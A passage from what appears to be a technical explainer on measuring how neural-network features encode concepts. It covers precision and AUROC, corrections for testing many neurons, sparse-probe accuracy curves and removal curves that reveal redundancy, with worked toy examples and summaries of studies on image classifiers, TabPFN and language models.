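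Much of the disagreement arises because precision depends on how common the concept is and AUROC doesn't. AUROC compares one random French text with one random other text, so the proportion of French texts doesn't affect it. If we test the broad neuron on 100 French texts and 100 random other texts, it will be on for only about four of the others, so its precision rises from 0.20 to 0.96 and its accuracy to 0.98. If a developer chose this neuron using a balanced dataset and then used it to monitor ordinary text, four out of five alarms would be false.

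Precision and recall also give clues about a feature's scope. High recall with low precision suggests that the feature responds to something broader than the concept. The broad neuron might respond to all Romance languages, or to French and several unrelated things, and we would have to read its 400 false alarms to find out which. High precision with low recall suggests that the feature responds to something narrower, such as French recipes or one part of a union. Each sport feature in SUBTYPES has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, like the narrow neuron.

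Precision and recall are harder to interpret for neurons whose activations vary continuously. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, so the same neuron can look broad at one threshold and narrow at another.

### The luckiest of many features

Researchers who search thousands of features for the best one will overestimate how good it is. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, none of them related to the concept, and we test each on 200 balanced examples. Each neuron's number of correct predictions behaves like the number of heads in 200 coin tosses, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of about 7. Any one neuron has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting 125 or more right, so we should expect about one of the 4,096 to reach that score, and the best neuron will look about 63% accurate by luck. If we also pick the best threshold and direction for each neuron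 on the same examples, that figure rises to about 65%.

The simplest remedy is to choose the neuron on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another. If the neuron was chosen by luck, its accuracy on the new examples falls back to about 50%. This corrects the accuracy estimate, but the method can still choose the wrong neuron. A neuron with a true accuracy of 60% would get about 120 of the first 200 examples right, and would usually score below the luckiest of the uninformative neurons. With 2,000 examples, the luckiest uninformative neuron reaches only about 54%, so the 60% neuron stands out.

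Another remedy is to require stronger evidence when testing more features. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability that at least one useless feature passes the test. To keep it below 5%, the *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the p-value threshold for each test. With 4,096 neurons, a neuron passes only if its p-value is at most about 0.000012, which requires classifying at least 131 of the 200 examples correctly.

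The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated. In the extreme case, testing 4,096 copies of one neuron amounts to a single test. A *max-statistic* test accounts for the correlations. Researchers shuffle the concept labels, score every neuron on the shuffled labels and record only the highest score. They repeat this many times, then accept a neuron if its score on the real labels exceeds at least 95% of the recorded scores.

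Small datasets make the problem worse. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) searched language models for neurons that respond to each of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. They used the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, 12 for each trait. They ranked the statements by each neuron's activation and scored the neuron by *average precision*, which is high when statements about the trait come near the top. The main model, Llama 3 8B, has about 459,000 MLP neurons. If every neuron ranked the statements at random, independently of the others, we would still expect about one to have nine statements about a given trait in its top 12.

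Harada and Hamada tested whether the neurons they selected have any effect. For some traits, setting the top 30% of neurons to extreme values moved a probe's prediction to the intended trait more than 80% of the time. The effect on the model's own answers was weaker. These results show that the neurons matter as a group, but a group that large could contain many that ranked highly by luck.

### "Object detectors" in image classifiers

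Researchers had a similar dispute about image classifiers before language models became the main subject of this research. Some reported hidden units that detect objects such as lamps, while others found little sign of such units, and they often used different measures. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) applied the competing measures to the same units. The study covered about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and used 721,536 images from 1,000 categories.

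The strictest measure was *localist selectivity*, which requires every image in a category to activate the unit more strongly than every image outside it. This matches the idea of a grandmother cell. Earlier researchers had used two more lenient measures:

- *Precision among the top 60 images.* If 50 of the 60 images that activate a unit most are lamps, the score is 0.83. An influential earlier study called a unit an object detector if it scored above 0.75. But 50 lamps are only about 7% of the lamps in a category of 720, so the unit might ignore the rest.
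- *Class-conditional mean activity selectivity* (CCMAS). This is (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A), where μ_A is the unit's average activation on the category and μ_¬A is its average on all other images. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for one lighthouse in ten and 0 for every other image. The averages are 1 and 0, so it gets the maximum score of 1 even though it misses 90% of lighthouses.

Gale and colleagues preferred measures from signal detection theory, especially *informedness*, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of images outside the category for which the unit's activation stays below the threshold. They computed informedness for every category and threshold and kept the highest value for each unit.

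The measures gave very different results for the same units, and both precision and CCMAS overestimated their selectivity. Even the most selective units missed many images in their category, responded to many images outside it, or both. None was nearly as selective as the grandmother cells that some of the same researchers had previously found in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Those cells appeared when a network had to remember several words at once, but not when it learned words one at a time.

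Gale and colleagues also examined units that other researchers had labelled as object detectors in two newer classifiers. The labels came from Network Dissection, which compares the region of an image where a unit is active with the region that shows the object. A unit counts as a detector if the overlap exceeds 4% of the area that the two regions cover together. These units also had low recall and many false alarms.

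The team concluded that such classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but this conclusion depends on what counts as an object, because they compared units only with the network's output categories. ImageNet, the source of the AlexNet images, divides dogs into more than 100 breeds, so a unit that detected dog faces perfectly would have a high false-alarm rate for any one breed.

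Informedness can also overstate how well a unit predicts a small category. A unit with a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 has a high informedness of 0.75. But if the category contains 720 images and about 720,800 fall outside it, the unit responds to about 580 images in the category and about 36,000 outside it.

### Selectivity in a model of tables

The selectivity scale that Knauer and Rodner applied to TabPFN measures how exclusively a neuron carries information about one concept in a given list. They computed the mutual information between each neuron and each diagnostic code, then the fraction of all neurons that had at least as much mutual information with that code. The negative logarithm of this fraction is the neuron's *surprisal* for the code. The neuron's *selectivity* for the code is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes.

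Surprisal depends only on a neuron's rank. Among the 2,304 neurons studied, the one with the most information about a code gets a surprisal of ln 2,304 = 7.74, even if it predicts the code badly. One neuron with this maximum surprisal had a selectivity of only 0.30, and the result was not significant. The most selective neuron, which scored 0.73 for congenital malformations, had a surprisal of 6.13, so it ranked about fifth for that code.

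The significance test also depends almost entirely on selectivity. The smallest possible p-value for a rank is 1/N, where N is the number of neurons. To correct for testing every neuron-code pair on two measures, the researchers multiplied p-values by 2NC, where C is the number of codes. The smallest corrected value for a rank is therefore 2C, so a rank can never be significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers reported the best neuron for each of four prediction tasks, and two were significant, including the one for congenital malformations.

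A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), replaces the ranks with mutual information scaled from 0 to 1, called *saliency*. It redefines selectivity as a neuron's saliency for one code divided by its total saliency for all codes. It also uses a max-statistic test and shuffles the patients rather than each code separately, which preserves the relations among codes. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective.

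Selectivity is a share of a total, so it depends on how many concepts are on the list. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for every other code. With two other codes on the list, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With 27 others, the same neuron's selectivity is 0.3/3.0 = 0.1. Knauer and colleagues saw this effect in their results, where neurons had higher selectivity for the 24 broad diagnostic categories than for the hundreds of specific ones. Selectivity values can therefore be compared only between studies that use the same list.

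The follow-up singled out different codes than the original study did, including depressive episodes and heart failure. It used a newer version of TabPFN and dropped specific codes with fewer than 100 cases, so we can't tell from the two studies which change caused the difference.

### Units that add something to the rest of the layer

Testing each feature alone cannot show whether it adds information about the concept beyond the other features. In COPIES, each of the ten features predicts the concept perfectly, but each would fail a test of whether it adds information beyond the other nine.

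*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) presents a method for such cases, called CUTTIE. It first groups a layer's units into a tree, with strongly correlated units on the same branch. On separate data, it tests whether the whole layer carries information about the target that the network predicts. If so, it tests whether each of the two main branches adds information beyond the rest of the layer, and continues down every branch that passes. The significance threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer and shrinks in proportion to group size. In a layer of 32 units, it is 0.0125 for a group of eight and about 0.0016 for a single unit. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% across the tree. With COPIES, the method could detect the ten features as a group even though it would not detect any of them individually.

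The researchers tested CUTTIE on simulated DNA sequences, using 32 units that each detected one short pattern. Sixteen of the patterns affected the outcome. CUTTIE kept the error rate close to 5%, while picking the 16 units with the highest average activation included an irrelevant unit in almost every run. This is a weak baseline because average activation doesn't depend on the outcome. Testing each unit separately with a Bonferroni correction was a more informative comparison. These tests almost always accepted at least one irrelevant unit when some irrelevant patterns tended to occur together with relevant ones.

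Units that predict the outcome on their own are valid by the standard of feature capacity. They count as errors only if a unit must also add something to the rest of the layer. Researchers therefore need to decide whether they want to measure what a unit predicts alone or what it adds before they choose a test.

When two units were nearly redundant, CUTTIE almost always found the pair or one of its members, even with 200 examples, but it needed at least 2,000 to identify the units individually. The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 cell types. It selected 112 of the 352 units, using scores for how much each unit contributes to the prediction. Many of the selected units detect patterns that match known binding sites for gene-regulating proteins.

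### Neurons in language models

In language models, a neuron's response to a concept also depends on the words that express it and the text around them. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tried to separate these influences for elements of Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 neurons. For the "for" loop, Wilam generated 1,440 prompts containing the loop and 1,440 containing the word "for" in other places, such as comments. Each neuron's score is its average activation on the loops minus its average on the other prompts, divided by its normal spread at similar positions in ordinary code. A neuron that averages 5 on loops and 1 on the other prompts, with a normal spread of 2, has a score of 2. If its activations follow a bell curve with that spread on both sets, the best threshold separates the two sets with about 84% accuracy. Under the same assumption, a score of 0.5 corresponds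 to about 60%.

Half of the prompts came from a second random draw to test how repeatable the scores are. The typical cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.986, where 1 means identical proportions. Wilam also shuffled the labels for 31 Python elements. For every element, the real pattern of scores was at least seven times stronger than the 95th percentile of the shuffled patterns. For the "for" loop, the top 5% of neurons from the two draws overlapped by 0.87, compared with 0.05 by chance. The top neurons for "for" in a loop and in a list comprehension, a compact way to build lists, overlapped by only about 0.26, so most of them respond to more than the word itself.

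A linear probe was much less informative for this purpose. It separated real uses of an element from other uses of its word with a median accuracy of at least 0.998 at every trained stage Wilam tested, so its accuracy hardly differed between elements or stages.

The profiles still depend on choices made before the measurement. Changing the mix of surrounding code in the prompts changed the scores more than twice as much as drawing new prompts from the same mix. The 5% cutoff also fixes the size of the top group at 7,373 neurons, whether one neuron carries the concept or 50,000 do, so the group's size is not evidence of how localised the concept is.

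As part of an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in open-weight models with other detectors a developer might use to monitor a model for harmful text (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and estimates of what each neuron adds to the output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

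Because the neurons were selected without labels, their scores could not have been inflated by luck on a labelled dataset, as happens when researchers pick the best of thousands. The trained classifiers had the advantage of learning from examples, and a classifier can also combine many features. If "harmful" covers threats, fraud, weapons advice and other kinds of text that activate different neurons, as the sports do in SUBTYPES, even the best single neuron would miss most harmful text.

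## How accuracy rises as features are added

A *k-sparse probe* is a linear probe that may use at most k features, so all but k of its weights are zero. The *concept capacity* of a representation is the highest accuracy such a probe can reach for a concept, for each value of k:

C(k) = max over sets S of at most k features of (accuracy of the best linear probe on S)

The *accuracy curve* plots C(k) against k. It starts at the feature capacity, because a linear probe on one feature is just a threshold, and ends at the accuracy of the best linear probe on the whole layer. The toy layers have these curves:

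| Layer | 1 feature | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COPIES | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VOTES | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SUBTYPES | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MIXED PAIR | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PARITY | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In VOTES, the best probe takes a majority vote. A second feature doesn't help, because the probe can only guess when the two disagree. With three features, the majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so its accuracy is 0.784. With 25 features, accuracy is about 0.98. In SUBTYPES, each sport makes up a tenth of all inputs, so each new feature raises accuracy by 0.1 until all five sports are covered.

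VOTES and SUBTYPES have the same accuracy with two features and differ by less than 0.02 with three. A few hundred test examples would not be enough to distinguish the two layers reliably with so few features, even though one layer's features are noisy and the other's are perfectly clean.

C(k) never falls as k grows, because the probe can give an extra feature a weight of zero. Measured curves sometimes fall, however, because a probe with more weights can overfit its training examples.

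### Choosing the best k features

Finding C(k) exactly would require comparing every possible set of k features. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, 11 billion sets of three and more than 10²⁹ sets of ten. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

As a shortcut, researchers usually score each feature on the training examples, keep the k features with the highest scores, fit a new probe to those features alone, and measure its accuracy on new examples. They refit because the weights of a probe fitted to the whole layer depend on features that the smaller probe lacks.

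Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways to choose the features, including two that they proposed themselves, adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing:

- *Mean difference.* The score is the absolute difference between a feature's average activation on inputs with the concept and its average on other inputs. This is very fast, but it favours features with large activations.
- *Mutual information.* This also detects features whose averages are the same. For example, a feature might be 0 whenever the concept is present and −1 or 1 equally often when it is absent. It determines the concept completely, but its mean difference is 0. A linear probe can't fully exploit such a feature, since a single threshold on it is right only 75% of the time.
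- *L1 weights.* Researchers fit a probe to the whole layer with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The score is the absolute value of a feature's weight.
- *Adaptive thresholding.* Researchers fit a probe to many features, drop those with the smallest weights, refit, and repeat. One run gives a probe for each of many values of k.
- *Optimal sparse probing.* An algorithm searches for the set of k features with the lowest training loss and proves that no other set does better. This is practical only for small k.

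Choosing features by their individual scores can miss the best set because the top features may be copies of one another. Suppose that three identical features agree with the concept 75% of the time, and two other features each agree with it 70% of the time, with errors independent of each other and of the copies' errors. Mean difference ranks the three copies first, and a probe on them is 75% accurate, while a probe on one copy and the two weaker features is 80.5% accurate.

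A feature that is useless alone can also be useful in combination with others. If one feature is A + B and another is B, the second carries no information about A, but subtracting it from the first gives A exactly. Ranking features by either mean difference or mutual information would put B last.

In practice, the methods gave similar results. The table shows F1 on new examples, averaged over Gurnee and colleagues' models and concepts, using the best layer for each.

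| Selection method | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Of the four scoring methods, L1 weights gave the worst single neuron but the best set of eight, perhaps because the L1 probe weighs the neurons jointly. The "optimal" sets are not guaranteed to be the best in the layer, because the researchers saved time by first narrowing each layer to the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stopping each search after a minute, a limit it often reached. They also say they narrowed layers to 1,024 neurons in all their experiments, so the random neurons may be better than neurons drawn at random from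 the whole layer.

Whatever the method, researchers will overestimate accuracy if the test examples influence which features they select, as described in the previous section. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) guards against this when it uses mutual information to choose 1, 20 or 100 sparse autoencoder latents. It tunes the probe by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training set, and each time it repeats the selection without the held-out part.

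### Good rankings and good classifiers

Early work on individual neurons often used one classifier both to rank the neurons and to test the ranking. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranked neurons by the weights of a linear classifier, then masked all but the top or bottom neurons in the same classifier. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, instead used a classifier that assumes each neuron's activations follow a bell curve. They studied grammatical properties in 36 languages and found that most are reliably encoded by a few neurons. The information was more concentrated in fastText, a set of word embeddings, than in BERT.

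Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out that accuracy with the top k neurons in such a test depends both on whether the ranking chose informative neurons and on how well the classifier uses them. To separate the two, they paired each of these two classifiers with seven rankings: one from each classifier, a third based on mean differences, the reverse of all three, and a random order. They tested every pairing on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual BERT with 768 neurons per layer.

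In almost half of the cases, each ranking beat the random order, which beat the reversed rankings, as expected. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the bell-curve classifier with random or even reversed rankings beat the linear classifier with its own best neurons. In other cases, the bell-curve classifier did so badly that the linear classifier beat it even when using random or reversed rankings.

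The bell-curve classifier succeeded partly by memorising which label went with which word. Once there were enough neurons, it had lower selectivity than the linear classifier, so more of its accuracy came from memorisation. But with few neurons, even the linear classifier did better with the bell-curve ranking than with its own, though its own ranking was better for larger sets.

Two accuracy curves are therefore comparable only if the same classifier and selection method produced both. Gurnee and colleagues propose optimal sparse probing to remove the error that comes from ranking features. This works only for small k, and the set it finds is optimal only for the kind of probe used in the search.

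### Why a curve rises

A rising curve shows that no single feature is enough, but it does not by itself establish that the network has spread the concept over many neurons. At least four different arrangements produce a rising curve, and they have different implications for how the network represents the concept.

SUBTYPES is a *union*, in which each feature stands for one part of the concept. VOTES is *pooled noisy evidence*. A concept can also be a *conjunction* of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a network could represent with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Suppose half of a dataset's examples are about living female soccer players and the other half lack exactly one of the three properties, with each property missing equally often. The "living" neuron correctly classifies all the positive examples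 and a third of the negative ones, so its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67. Requiring the "female" neuron to be active as well raises accuracy to 0.83, and requiring all three raises it to 1.0.

The last arrangement is *superposition*. Suppose three polysemantic neurons all respond to the phrase "social security". The first also responds to "prime factors" and "credit card", the second to "prime factors" and "blood pressure", and the third to "credit card" and "blood pressure". If half of the examples contain "social security" and the other three phrases are equally common in the rest, the accuracy is again 0.67 with one neuron, 0.83 with two and 1.0 with all three.

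Researchers can tell some of these arrangements apart by checking which features are active together when the concept is present:

| Arrangement | Accuracy with 1, 2 and 3 features | Features active when the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| Union (SUBTYPES) | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | Exactly one of five |
| Pooled noisy evidence (VOTES) | 0.70, 0.70, 0.78 | About 70%, in varying combinations |
| Conjunction | 0.67, 0.83, 1.00 | All three |
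| Superposition | 0.67, 0.83, 1.00 | All three |

Co-activation separates the union and the noisy evidence from the rest, but it can't separate the conjunction from the superposition. In both of these cases, all three neurons are on for every positive example and exactly two are on for every negative one, so no statistic computed from these activations could tell them apart. Researchers need to look at a wider range of text and judge whether the things that activate each neuron share a meaning, as living things do but "social security, prime factors or credit card" do not.

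A curve can also rise because the axes do not line up with the concepts. This is the only reason accuracy rises from 0.75 to 1.0 in MIXED PAIR, which has two features for two concepts and so has no superposition.

An experiment in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) suggests that pooling noisy evidence plays a part in real networks. The researchers studied the last hidden layers of wide image classifiers, which had 512 or 1,024 neurons. They kept a random subset of neurons, set the rest to zero and measured the classifier's accuracy, repeating this 500 times for each subset size. Above a certain size, the excess error over the minimum shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons kept. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore halved the excess error, much as averaging four times as many measurements halves the uncertainty.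 The errors in VOTES fall faster, from 0.30 with one feature to less than 0.02 with 25, because its features make independent mistakes.

### Compound words and contexts in Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues' *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* established k-sparse probing as a way to study these arrangements in large language models. It tested more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts came from ten collections, including parts of speech, programming languages, compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation.

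They chose 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each one, the probe had to distinguish the full phrase from texts containing only one of the two words. Many individual neurons did this almost perfectly, so adding more neurons to the probe barely raised accuracy. This test alone would suggest that the models have dedicated neurons for compound words.

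In a wider sample of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". No single neuron could identify "social security" in ordinary text, but the sum of three polysemantic neurons in the same layer separated it almost perfectly from every other token combination observed.

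The researchers consider this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Word pairs suit superposition because there are far more common phrases than neurons, and only one pair can end at a given token, so the network never has to represent two at once. As further evidence, they found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, a pattern that filters out interference between overlapping concepts in small models.

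They also looked at the probe's loss, which keeps falling after its accuracy has levelled off, as the probe becomes more confident. The loss for compound words fell steadily as they added neurons, until adding more didn't help. They suggest this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. If so, accuracy curves underestimate that number, because a model may need more separation between phrases than a probe needs to classify them.

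The results were different for contexts, such as the language of a text. The researchers found individual neurons that seem to respond only to French, to code in the programming language Go, or to US patent documents. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" only in Go, although many programming languages use it. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers.

The researchers checked whether the models use such neurons by setting a single French neuron to zero and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the smallest model, the loss on French text rose by an average of 8%. In the largest, which has more than 40 times as many neurons, it rose by only 0.2%. The loss in other contexts barely changed. The larger model may have other neurons that serve a similar function, as in COPIES, but removing one neuron can't establish this.

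The researchers do not claim to have proved that even these neurons each have only one meaning. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons do not activate in code comments.

A high F1 score can be misleading. One neuron for the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 on a dataset whose negative examples were random tokens from outside paper titles. But when the researchers counted all its activations, fewer than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are too rare among random tokens to affect the score much. Using weather reports as negative examples for "politician" would cause the same problem.

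For some concepts, accuracy rose slowly as the probe used more neurons. The researchers hoped to find a neuron for falsehood using a dataset of true and false statements, but sparse probes did badly. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% on the best layer. They suspect that the probe was detecting the effect of an unexpected word on the model, rather than falsehood itself. That would fit with the probe pooling noisy evidence from many neurons, though they did not test this explanation.

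### Larger and newer models

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how the curves change with model size, using between 1 and 256 neurons. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach the same F1. This trend was clear for programming languages and facts about people. For parts of speech and compound words, the number of neurons needed barely changed, and for some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest. Researchers also use "sparsity" to mean how many concepts are active in a single input, which *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) estimates.

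The researchers propose two explanations. Larger models may learn rarer concepts that smaller models never represent with single neurons. They may also split a broad concept into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code, and shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron's meaning was more precise. The layer would change from SINGLE to SUBTYPES, and the concept would look more distributed on the curve.

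In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) probed the neurons of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on 113 yes/no tasks, such as detecting sentiment, toxicity or a programming language. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.883 with one neuron, 0.908 with four and 0.925 with 16. They also report a one-neuron average of 0.856 for the same model, so the starting point is less certain than the gradual rise. All of these figures are somewhat too high because they picked the best layer for each task by its test score.

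They then repeated the compound-word experiment with 1,500 word pairs. The selected neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, but the text that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained the right pair. They also tested transcoders, networks that learn to imitate an MLP block with sparse features. The selected transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right pair for 75.6% of pairs. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that has many more neurons but uses only some of them for each token, did so for 20.1%. The results support Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion that a probe can be very accurate without finding a neuron dedicated to a phrase.

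Accuracy can rise more slowly for abstract concepts. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. The table shows the probes' accuracy for ambition, in percent.

| Model and layer | 20 directions | 40 | 80 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 15 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 32 | 73 | 84 | 88 | 92 |
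| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | 77 | 80 | 83 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 1 | 65 | 67 | 74 | 69 |

The curve in the last row falls, probably because the probe on all 896 directions overfitted. The features here are principal components, the directions along which the representations vary most, rather than neurons. The researchers took the first 20, 40 or 80 components without checking which best predicted ambition. A slow rise could therefore mean that ambition is spread over many directions, or that it lies in a few directions along which the representations vary little. These curves are lower bounds on concept capacity for the components, and we can't infer from them how many neurons carry the concept.

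### Removing the most influential training images

If a network learned a concept from a few crucial examples, training it without them might change how many features carry the concept. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, using ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on a tenth of ImageNet. They studied the concept "snake", which covers 17 of ImageNet's categories, and the concept of a transition from a finely textured region of an image to a smooth one, such as pomegranate seeds against a flat background.

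The researchers trained 20 networks, fitted a probe for each concept, and used the TRAK method to estimate how much each training image influenced the probe's predictions. They then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images, retrained the networks, and fitted new probes with different numbers of features. To make a probe sparse, they trained it for half the usual time, set all but its k largest weights to zero, and continued training the remaining weights.

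Accuracy generally rose with k, the number of features a probe used, and sparse probes did much worse than probes on the whole layer. When Konz and colleagues removed 10,000 images, the curves for both concepts stayed essentially the same, and the concepts were still easiest to detect in the same part of the network. The researchers take this as some evidence that networks learn a concept from many examples rather than from a few special ones.

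The experiment was a weak test of that idea. TRAK gave most images of a concept similar scores, so there may have been no small group of crucial images to remove. The test set for texture transitions had only 20 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points. Retraining may also have changed which features represented the concept, and the curve would not reveal this because it shows only how many features a probe needs.

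### What a flat curve leaves open

Like feature capacity, a flat curve can't distinguish SINGLE from COPIES, because it shows that one feature is enough but not that it is the only one. Likewise, any short list of neurons that predicts a concept may not be the only one, because adding substitutes to a probe that already has enough features doesn't improve its accuracy.

L1 selection makes this problem worse. In COPIES, a probe can put a weight of 1 on one feature or a weight of 0.1 on each of the ten. Both options give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so the choice between them is arbitrary. An L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights, is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so it favours spreading the weight.

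Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used this difference to examine claims that a few neurons can be used to detect when a language model is making up an answer. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons, an L1 probe for false answers to biomedical questions selected just eight neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.974. But these neurons were not special, since across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. At most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the top neurons of an L2 probe. Resampling the training examples also changed which neurons were selected, and the resulting sets overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets.

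Comparing selected neurons with random ones shows roughly how many other neurons carry the same information. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which also covers hallucinations, compared sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons with 250 random sets of the same size from the same layers. The selected sets beat the random average with up to 64 neurons in a Mistral model, and slightly with up to 128 in a Llama model. Beyond those sizes, random sets did about as well, which suggests that many neurons carry some of the information. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, random sets reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86. The L1 probes in that study kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, far more than in Cavus and colleagues' study. The number an L1 probe keeps depends on the data and the penalty strength, so it is not a count of the neurons that carry a concept.

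*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked the 352,256 neurons of Llama 2 7B by how well each indicated the answer to a language task, then trained probes on groups of neurons from every part of the ranking. Accuracy fell only gradually from the top to the bottom, and even probes trained on the lowest-ranked neurons did better than random guessing.

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, probed BERT for whether a person or a language model had written a text. For each of six language models, L1 probes repeatedly selected the same 45 to 62 of BERT's 9,216 coordinates. Probes on those coordinates alone were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes on all 9,216. But when the researchers replaced the values of the selected coordinates with their averages, the probes on all coordinates stayed nearly as accurate.

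## What remains when the best features are removed

A representation is *redundant* for a concept if it still predicts the concept after some of the features that carry it are removed. The coordinates that Blicharz and Grunwald neutralised evidently had substitutes elsewhere in BERT. An accuracy curve can't show such substitutes.

The *removal curve* measures this. It plots the accuracy that a new linear probe can reach after we take away the m features whose loss does the most damage:

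R(m) = min over sets S of m features of (accuracy of the best linear probe on the features outside S)

As with the accuracy curve, an exact search is impractical, so we remove features from the top of a ranking and fit a new probe each time. The curves below are for the toy layers, with 25 features in VOTES.

| Layer | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
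| COPIES | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| VOTES | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SUBTYPES | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MIXED PAIR | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PARITY | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SINGLE and COPIES have identical accuracy curves but very different removal curves. For COPIES, the accuracy curve alone would suggest that the concept is localised, but the removal curve shows that it is redundant. Ten features carry the concept, and a developer needs only one of them to detect it but has to find all ten to delete it.

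Together, the two curves sort the toy layers into four groups:

| | Accuracy drops after a few removals | Accuracy survives many removals |
|---|---|---|
| **One feature is enough** | SINGLE | COPIES |
| **Several features are needed** | SUBTYPES, MIXED PAIR, PARITY | VOTES |

PARITY belongs in its cell only if we treat 0.75, the best a linear probe can do, as full accuracy. The boundaries between cells are also a matter of degree. VOTES loses accuracy too if we remove enough features, falling to 0.78 with 22 of the 25 gone. The local term of the Feature Monosemanticity Score, discussed later, is based on the drop in accuracy after removing the best features.

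### Random subsets of a layer

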